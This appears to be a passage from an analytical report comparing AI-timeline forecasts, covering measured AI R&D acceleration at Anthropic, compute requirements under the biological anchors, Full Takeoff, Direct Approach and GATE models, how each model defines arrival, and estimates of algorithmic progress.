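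The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *Former OpenAI Researcher Revises Forecast* (2026). That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

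METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 80% gives 0.72, which is presumably how Lifland and colleagues arrived at a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The 1.7-fold speedup put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although overall progress had been behind that scenario a few months earlier.

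Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup of individual researchers, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through both training compute and better algorithms, so if AI doubles overall progress only by improving algorithms, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold. Maintaining the faster pace takes still more labour because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

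With an uplift of 10, the forecasters' simple rule leaves a little over one doubling, so an Automated Coder would arrive around April 2027. This check is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research work and the rule covers coding. It still shows how far the new evidence was from Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2.

### Filtering the simulated runs

Lifland and colleagues didn't have time to rebuild their model, so they kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress in November 2026 by about as much as they had inferred from METR's report. Among those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

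The date is early because, in the median run that met the November condition, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, so it had only a short way to go. The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This made the dates later, because a typical run that met only the November condition had a larger speedup by then.

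Filtering is a sensible way to update a model on one new observation, but it can only choose among futures the model already produces. An observation this unlikely may mean the model is wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. If Anthropic's acceleration came from something the simulation leaves out, the surviving runs match the speedup for the wrong reasons, and their later progress is weak evidence of what will happen next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

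They also used several simpler methods, which gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

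The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecasters account for uncertainty in the inputs, and the two for the capabilities index depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier. Most of these methods are cautious because they ignore any further acceleration from automation, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A simple model by Davidson also gave a date in 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. All of these estimates rely on recent progress at a few companies, and several use data from Anthropic alone, so they provide little independent support for one another.

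In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He had expected something like METR's result. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold six weeks before METR published, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

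### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Most of the evidence for the 80% is missing from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to take the explanation for it on trust.

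*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The evidence for this is among the material Anthropic removed. METR also thought that other factors probably played a larger part than AI in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then. Most of the measurements involve tasks with clear answers, so the speedup on open-ended research could be smaller.

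Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of that gain in logarithmic terms. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half. AI would then speed up progress about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and filtering on that speedup would keep more of the original runs and give a later date. The feedback would still be real, because AI gave the company its reason to buy the extra compute. But it would depend on how long the company could keep increasing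 its research compute, which is much harder than running more copies of an AI.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress. This is consistent with METR's finding, because Anthropic and DeepMind may be at different stages. The AI Futures Model concerns the leading company, so strong feedback at one company is enough for an early date. But DeepMind's report suggests that Anthropic's speedup may not extend to every leading developer.

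DeepMind's account may have changed since then. An interview with its new head by Morris (2026) of the *Financial Times*, published in Arabic on 29 November, was headlined, in translation, "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves". The headline is weak evidence against the October report, and an executive has reasons to emphasise such gains in the company's products.

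## How much compute each model says is needed

These models' compute requirements range from 10^32 FLOP to more than 10^36, but the raw numbers can't be compared because each is based on the algorithms of a particular year. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms may be easier to meet than one of 10^34 FLOP with 2025 algorithms.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range | Algorithms of |
|---|---|---|---|
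| Biological anchors | 10^35 FLOP | 10^28 to 10^41 | 2020 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 10^36 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^39 | 2022 |
| Full Takeoff Model, 2025 rerun | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | up to 10^35 | 2022 |
| Direct Approach, Barnett's own estimate | 10^32 FLOP | 10^29 to 10^35 | 2023 |
| GATE | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | 2025 |
| AI Futures Model | none in FLOP | none in FLOP | none |

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) shows its combined distribution as a chart. Davidson took the median to be 10^35 FLOP and raised it tenfold for his harder milestone. Epoch AI based the default in *GATE*, 10^36.5 FLOP, on a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. Because the three highest figures in the table all come from that report, their agreement adds no evidence.

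The ranges measure different things. The biological anchors range runs from the median of the lowest anchor to the median of the highest. Davidson's contains the requirements he used when comparing his model with Cotra's, and Barnett's covers one standard deviation on either side of his central estimate. GATE's runs from the lowest to the highest value a user can enter.

The base years are also uncertain. Davidson's summary gives 10^36 FLOP for 2020 algorithms, but his online model gives the same number for 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the choice of year changes the requirement by a factor of nine. The table uses 2022 because the simulation does.

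### Converting to 2025 algorithms

To convert a requirement, a forecaster divides it by the gain in algorithms since its base year:

R₂₀₂₅ = R_b ÷ a^(2025 − b)

Here b is the base year and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. Correcting Davidson's figure for three years of threefold improvement divides it by 27, from 10^36 FLOP to about 4 × 10^34. Correcting Barnett's figure for two years at the same rate divides it by nine, from 10^32 to about 10^31.

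| Estimate | 2025 algorithms, improving threefold a year | 2025 algorithms, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 4 × 10^32 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Full Takeoff Model | 4 × 10^34 FLOP | 4 × 10^35 FLOP |
| Full Takeoff Model, 2025 rerun | 7 × 10^30 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Direct Approach, Barnett's own estimate | 10^31 FLOP | 6 × 10^31 FLOP |
| GATE | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

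At threefold a year, Barnett's estimate and the rerun's differ by a factor of only 1.5, though Barnett's comes from text prediction and the rerun's from the tasks AI could do in 2024. The agreement must be partly luck, since Barnett's standard deviation is a factor of a thousand in each direction.

The estimates derived from Cotra's instead move further apart when converted. They start within a factor of about 30 of one another, but after conversion the highest is almost 8,000 times the lowest. Most of the increase comes from GATE. Its default of 10^36.5 FLOP counts as a 2025 figure because GATE measures software gains from the start of 2025, but Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms. Converting the default to 2025 algorithms first would have given about 10^34 FLOP. GATE also covers physical work, which might justify a higher number, but Epoch AI doesn't give that as its reason.

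The last column of the table uses Cotra's slower rate of progress, which Epoch AI gives as a doubling every two to three years. At 2.5 years per doubling, three years of progress reduces Davidson's requirement by a factor of 2.3 instead of 27, to 4 × 10^35 FLOP. That is about twelve times the requirement at the faster rate. Cotra's own median needs five years of correction, so the results at the two rates differ by a factor of 60.

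Cotra started from a study that retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative tasks because researchers could optimise directly for the image benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress on a task that no AI could yet do. Astral Codex Ten argues that the benchmark instead understated progress at the frontier, because matching an old image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains. Later measurements support faster progress than she assumed, but they also come from existing benchmarks, so they don't fully answer her worry about transformative tasks.

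The choice of rate barely affects the rerun, which started from the best systems of 2024 and scaled up their compute threefold for each year since 2022 to express it in 2022 terms. Converting to 2025 at the same rate mostly undoes that step. Using Cotra's rate for both steps gives about 10^31 FLOP, close to the 7 × 10^30 at the faster rate. An estimate based on recent systems needs little correction, but one from 2020 depends heavily on the rate, which forecasters still dispute.

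The AI Futures Model states its requirement as a multiple of current effective compute, not as FLOP in a base year, so converting it to FLOP takes some extra assumptions. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year, it reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, measured with 2025 algorithms. In the earlier time-horizon illustration, an Automated Coder needed 1,200 times current effective compute, which would be about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, the same as the rerun's figure. The match is weak evidence of real agreement, because the horizons in that example were illustrative and an Automated Coder only has to write software.

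### Biology, text and tasks

A training run that fails to produce transformative AI is evidence against every biological estimate at or below the compute it used, but no run can confirm an estimate until someone builds the system. In 2020, Cotra used this reasoning to cut back the smallest requirements, removing about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

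The same rule would now remove much more if algorithms improved threefold a year. The largest run at the start of 2025 would then be equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the median of the lifetime anchor, and nobody had built a transformative model. The short-horizon anchor's median, about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, is still some 70 times the estimate for the end of 2026. At Cotra's slower rate, the early 2025 run was equivalent to only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the lifetime anchor would remain.

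Cotra also argued against requirements above the evolution anchor. She estimated that the nervous systems of all animals together perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. That is less computation than evolution did in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Cotra thought someone could defend a 25% chance that every anchor is too low, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50%.

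Other checks on the brain comparison are less precise. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She saw no obvious conflict with what those models could do, but no common test exists for language models and mice.

Astral Codex Ten compared the horizon lengths with METR's measurements, which by early 2026 showed AI completing tasks that take people hours. It concluded that a horizon of seconds is too short, and thought a horizon of years was unlikely because people can divide most projects into smaller pieces. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. A model that gets feedback after short stretches of experience might still learn to complete long tasks, so the comparison doesn't rule out the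 short-horizon anchor.

The text-prediction estimate is easier to test in principle, but until someone measures the slowdown factor, it depends on a poll of Epoch AI staff. The scaling law behind it also comes from models trained on internet text, while the milestone concerns scientific papers, a difference the staff tried to allow for in their guesses.

The rerun's estimate depends most directly on something forecasters can observe now, the share of AI research tasks that current systems can do. It starts from a guess that the best systems of 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP with 2022 algorithms, could do 2.5% of those tasks. It then applies Davidson's assumption that AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to all of them. If the 2024 share was 1% instead, the requirement rises only from 2 × 10^32 to 5 × 10^32 FLOP. If going from 1% to all tasks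 also takes eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises to about 10^35 FLOP.

The requirement is therefore much more sensitive to the gap than to the share of tasks, and the gap is harder to observe. Davidson based the gap partly on how human abilities vary with brain size, so even this estimate depends partly on biology. But forecasters can update the share every few months and use each new observation to test their estimate of the gap.

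If AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as Cotra's 2026 estimate suggests, Davidson's formula for the gain from automation implies that AI does roughly 54% to 90% of research tasks. The rerun's central scenario didn't reach 50% until the end of 2027.

If AI needed about 6 × 10^27 effective FLOP to do half of the tasks, Davidson's spacing implies that automating research would take 2.3 orders of magnitude more, or about 10^30 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. That is a seventh of the rerun's figure. This estimate is weak evidence about the whole economy, since it comes from one company and Davidson expected research to be easier to automate than other work. AI also does many jobs that staff would otherwise have skipped, so a tenfold gain in output may overstate its share of the original work.

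### Compute at run time

Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering. A requirement stated in training FLOP leaves this out, so some critics complain that it no longer describes the best systems. Astral Codex Ten agrees that reasoning models bent the trend in time horizons, but says the effect is probably too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast. That answer was reasonable for a forecast starting in 2020, but it is weaker now because only about three orders of magnitude separate 6 × 10^27 FLOP from the rerun's requirement, and a gain worth one or two of them would make a large difference.

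GATE builds the gain into its requirement. Its measure of capability is

training compute × (run-time multiplier)^(1/m)

The evidence puts m between 1 and 2. GATE uses 2, which makes running a model with 100 times as much compute equivalent to a training run ten times larger. If m were 1, it would be equivalent to a training run 100 times larger. Most individual techniques, such as sampling many answers and choosing the best, can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and running a model, and combinations rarely shift more than a few.

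The largest run-time increase allowed in GATE would cut the training run required in the rerun from 7 × 10^30 to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That increase wouldn't reconcile the estimates, because GATE's default requirement is more than 100,000 times the rerun's.

Relying this heavily on run time would also take a great deal of compute. In GATE, a digital worker on the hardest task uses 10^24 FLOP a year if the training run was large enough. If the run was 300 times too small, each worker needs 100,000 times as much, or 10^29 FLOP a year, which is ten times what all the world's chips could supply for running AI at the start of 2025. A company might therefore demonstrate such a system without being able to replace even one employee with it. Training happens once, and every copy benefits from it. GATE's full training requirement of 3 × 10^36 FLOP could run about three trillion workers for a year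 at 10^24 FLOP each, so training still accounts for most of the compute needed to reach the milestone.

The same run-time discount doesn't apply to all the other estimates. Cotra assumed a model working at roughly human speed, making between 0.1 and 10 passes through the network per second, so her figure doesn't account for long reasoning. The rerun's 2.5% already reflects what OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, could do with the run-time compute it had in 2024. Subtracting GATE's full allowance from the rerun's requirement would count part of that gain twice.

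## What each model counts as arrival

A model's compute requirement depends on what the AI must be able to do, which is why Davidson's requirement is ten times Cotra's. The AI Futures Project uses one model to forecast dates for several milestones. The table defines each milestone roughly as its source does.

| Model | Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Transformative model | A developer can afford to train AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast |
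| Direct Approach | Human-like scientific text | A model can write at least a paper's length of text before an expert judge recognises it as a machine |
| Full Takeoff Model | Full cognitive automation | AI can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does them |
| GATE | Share of automated tasks | AI can do a given share of all tasks in the economy, including physical ones |
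| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| AI Futures Model | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| AI Futures Model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

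Cotra defines arrival by AI's effect on the world rather than by its abilities. The economy would double in about 2.5 years instead of 25, or grow roughly 32% a year. She told Filan that she usually pictured one deep-learning model, or a group of similar ones, automating enough tasks to speed up growth that much. Karnofsky's summary of her report focuses on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

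GATE gives a rough estimate of how much automation Cotra's definition would require. In its default run, growth passes 30% a year, enough to meet the definition, when AI can do 50–70% of tasks. If that share rises steadily, this would happen around 2029 to 2031, three to five years before full automation in about 2034.

Cotra also lowered her own estimate of what would count as transformative, which, according to Epoch AI, was one reason she brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022. Some of that shift therefore came from a change of milestone rather than from faster expected AI progress.

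### Affordable or built

Cotra's arrival date is the year when a large enough training run becomes affordable. Neither her model nor the Direct Approach includes the work of designing the run, gathering the data or starting again after a failure.

Davidson defines the requirement as the compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained the AI, given two to five years to experiment with it. If developers needed all that time after getting the chips, the AI would arrive two to five years after the compute became affordable. The delay is probably shorter, because developers scale up in steps and learn from each one.

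The feedback models simulate training runs being carried out, so their dates are for AI that has been trained. They still leave out some delays. In Davidson's program, for example, companies can use a new AI as soon as they have trained it.

### Able to do the work or doing it

Davidson considered defining takeoff by economic growth, such as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could hold it back long after AI had become very capable, so he counted the tasks AI can do instead.

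Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely. This includes some of a plumber's work, such as making sense of what the plumber sees. AI can "readily" automate such a task if companies could profitably switch to AI within a year, even if none has. Davidson's milestone could therefore arrive while most people still have their jobs.

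In practice, it is hard to measure AI's abilities without looking at how much people use it. Davidson cited estimates that put the AI market at $10–100 billion when he wrote. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1%. But sales depend on adoption, so this method underestimates AI's abilities if most companies are slow to adopt it. Davidson also acknowledged that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, because new ones keep appearing.

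Lifland and colleagues define their company milestones by a hypothetical choice between AI and human staff. AI could pass this test despite being worse than people at some parts of the job, as long as it got more done overall. The model's calculation for an Automated Coder is stricter, because it uses the point when AI can do all the coding.

In GATE, AI's ability to do a task and its use on that task are almost the same thing. The planner assigns digital workers to any task where they are worth their compute, and customer reluctance doesn't delay their use.

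### Research or the whole economy

An AI that could replace a company's researchers might still be unable to run a law firm or fix a roof. The Superhuman AI Researcher covers research at an AI company, while TED-AI and Davidson's milestone cover cognitive work across the economy. GATE adds physical work. The gaps between milestones within a single model give some idea of how many years these differences add to the arrival date.

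| Model and source of the estimate | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, median simulation | 20% of all cognitive tasks | 100% | 2.9 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, median simulation | 20% of hardware and software research tasks | 100% | 4.3 years |
| GATE, default run | 30% of all tasks, including physical ones | 100% | about 7 years |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 1 year |
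| AI Futures Model, Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | superintelligence | 60% chance of less than 3 years |

Davidson's 2.9 years is the median of a wide range of simulated results. The step takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of his simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. His personal estimate was also about three years, with an even wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

Research takes longer to automate than the economy as a whole, even though Davidson expected it to be easier to automate, because AI starts on research earlier, when there is less automation to speed up progress. If AI finishes automating research no later than it finishes the rest of cognitive work, the two medians imply that it reaches 20% of research tasks at least 1.4 years before it reaches 20% of all cognitive tasks. Davidson's personal estimates, five years for research and three for the whole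 economy, put this lead at two years or more. These calculations are approximate, because the difference between two medians isn't the median difference. Davidson's summary doesn't give the lead at the end, but it is probably shorter, since progress in the simulation is much faster by then.

The AI Futures Model covers the final stages more directly. The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI, which they describe as able to automate all white-collar work, arriving within about a year of each other. TED-AI comes before superintelligence, so Lifland's December estimate implies that TED-AI would probably arrive within three years after an Automated Coder.

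These short gaps depend on a weak part of the model. The model simulates software research in detail, but it converts research ability into general ability with a rule its makers call very rough. If skill at AI research carries over poorly to other professions, TED-AI could come much later, while the dates for the earlier milestones would stay the same.

### Two wordings of full automation

Forecasts made without a compute model can also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply,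 and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last. That may have made them think harder about the difficult cases.

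Respondents may also have pictured machines actually replacing workers, although both questions were explicitly about feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly states that the occupations milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, so some respondents probably misread the definition the same way.

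The date for tasks seems more reliable than the date for occupations. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own fields had come during their careers, and extrapolated from the answers. By this method the median field would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. But even the date for tasks varies with the form of the question. People asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

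AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, has since tried combining the two wordings in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. In the combined forecast, the median expert gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only the 2047 figure therefore gives the more optimistic half of the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers remain the latest published.

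A smaller and newer panel used another definition. In April and May 2026, its experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To qualify, the AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

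The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the median to roughly 2057. The definition is easier to meet than that of TED-AI, which has to beat the top experts at virtually everything. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree would add some delay, but hardly three decades. Most of the difference between this panel and the AI Futures Project must therefore come from disagreement about AI progress rather than from the definitions.

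### The dates in one sequence

The table lists the models' milestones in rough order of difficulty. The Direct Approach's position is uncertain because an AI system might write convincing papers before it could do the research behind them.

| Milestone | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Model, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Human-like scientific text | Direct Approach | 2036 originally, 2029 after revision |
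| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Model and simpler methods, November 2026 | 2027 |
| Transformative model, affordable | Biological anchors | 2052 |
| All cognitive tasks | Full Takeoff Model | 2043 |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Model and simpler methods, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| All tasks, including physical ones | GATE | 2034 |

The difficulty of the milestones doesn't explain the order of the dates. The table lists the milestones from easiest to hardest, but the latest date belongs to one in the middle, 18 years after the date for the hardest.

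Using the same milestone for every model doesn't bring their dates closer together. If they all used Davidson's, the automation of all cognitive tasks, Cotra's compute requirement would rise tenfold. That would add about 1.8 years at the growth rate she expected and move her date from 2052 to about 2054. The AI Futures Project's forecast would move from 2027 to around 2028, using TED-AI as the nearest equivalent. The gap between the earliest and latest dates would grow from 25 years to about 26.

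Definitions matter more among the recent forecasts. These run only from 2027 to 2034, so a gap of one to three years between milestones is a large part of the spread. The 2025 rerun of the Full Takeoff Model, which gives about 2030, is best compared with the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because both concern AI research. The three years between them mostly reflect disagreement about when the same event will happen. GATE and the TED-AI forecast are about six years apart. Physical work, which GATE counts and TED-AI doesn't, must explain some of that gap, but GATE gives no separate date for cognitive tasks, so it's unclear how much.

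## How fast the missing compute is supplied

A model's arrival date also depends on how quickly effective compute grows, and the older models used much lower growth rates than researchers have since measured. The table gives each input's annual growth factor.

| Source | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Training length | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, after 2025 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.3 | not counted | 1.2–1.4 | 2.1–2.6 |
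| Full Takeoff Model, online version | 1.9 | just over 1 | not counted | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Direct Approach, revised inputs | 3.0 | at least 1.3 | not counted | about 2 | at least 7 |
| GATE, start of 2025 | the planner decides | 1.3 | not counted | 1.7 | varies |
| Latest measurements | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 15 |

Most of the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. Part of the 3.5-fold rise comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for all other growth in spending. The figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's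 *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

### Two accounts of the old growth rates

Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute for both Cotra and Davidson, while the 2025 rerun of the Full Takeoff Model gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's online version. The lower figure follows from that version's inputs. World output grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of that computing used in the largest training run grows 55%. Together these multiply spending on the largest run by 1.9 each year. Research effort on software grows a little under 20% a year, which makes algorithms about 1.24 times as efficient each year. This brings the total to just under 2.4-fold, and slowly improving chips account for the rest.

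The 3.6 is harder to reproduce, because Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of at most 2.6-fold a year. It may include earlier years, when she expected spending to surge. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, GPT-3 would have cost about $3 million. Reaching a $1 billion run in 2025 from there takes spending growth of 3.2-fold a year, and better chips and algorithms raise the growth in effective compute to about 5.5-fold. An average over both periods could well be 3.6, but 2.5 better describes what either model assumed from 2025 onwards.

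The two accounts' measured values, 10.7 and 12, differ because they use slightly different figures for physical compute. Multiplying Epoch AI's newest figure, fivefold, by the same threefold gain from algorithms gives 15.

### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate up to 2025. The $1 billion training run she forecast for that year would have used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, the largest run listed in Epoch AI's key findings, used about 5 × 10^26.

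Over the same five years, she expected algorithms to become about four times as efficient. Their efficiency instead tripled each year, making them about 240 times as efficient. Her forecast of effective compute for 2025 was therefore too low by a factor of about 75, of which algorithms account for a factor of 60.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, in which a 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 model to reach the same performance. That is a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold reduction a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

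Most of the error came from the evidence she used. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between her own rate and a threefold annual improvement, measured in orders of magnitude a year. Her other sources gave similar or slower rates. Software for linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, had halved its running time about every 13 months, and Christiano read an older survey of six fields as showing halvings every 13 to 36 months. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

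Spending forecasts become a second large source of error after 2025. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson were close on spending, which is fair for the years up to 2025. But Cotra's model then has spending double only about every two years, and measured growth hasn't slowed to anything near that rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

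### How solid the threefold figure is

Researchers have produced a wide range of estimates of algorithmic progress:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, 2026 | 1.6 | training a small model of fixed size on fixed data |
| Gundlach, with better data | 2.2 | the same, allowing for better use of data |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 | pretraining of language models |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | 3 | the cost of running open models |
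| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 4–8 | benchmark scores, by model family |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 | all training, a personal best guess |
| MIRI | 60 | catching up with an existing level of ability |

The two estimates of about threefold measure different gains, so they agree less than they seem to. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of using AI models and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, so its threefold gain is for running a model, while Epoch AI's is for training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites both estimates along with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and questions what such figures measure.

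The error bars are also very wide. Anson Ho helped produce the original threefold estimate, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) he gives its 95% confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, as 1.5- to 64-fold. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long trend on them. His method also assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time, and researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess is still higher than the original estimate, at about tenfold a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50, mostly because the older estimates leave out much of the training after pretraining.

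Better data may explain part of the gain. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But estimates usually count only the small model's compute, and a developer at the frontier has no larger model to learn from. Catch-up rates are therefore probably too high for forecasting the first transformative AI, including the 60-fold figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excluded distilled models, so its 4- to 8-fold estimates are less affected.

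Some algorithms help more as training runs grow, which complicates timeline models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The other innovations tested added less than a factor of ten together. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the paper tested neither new data nor later stages of training.

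If this finding holds at larger scales, modellers can't treat algorithmic progress as a separate trend and simply multiply it by compute. Part of the measured threefold gain came from larger training runs, and the gain would shrink if those runs stopped growing.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates the progress that remains when scale is fixed. It uses data from a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Comparing the contest's records with the original 2019 model gave 1.6-fold progress a year. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at that size, but the contest also excludes gains that appear only in large models, so 1.6 is a conservative estimate for the frontier.

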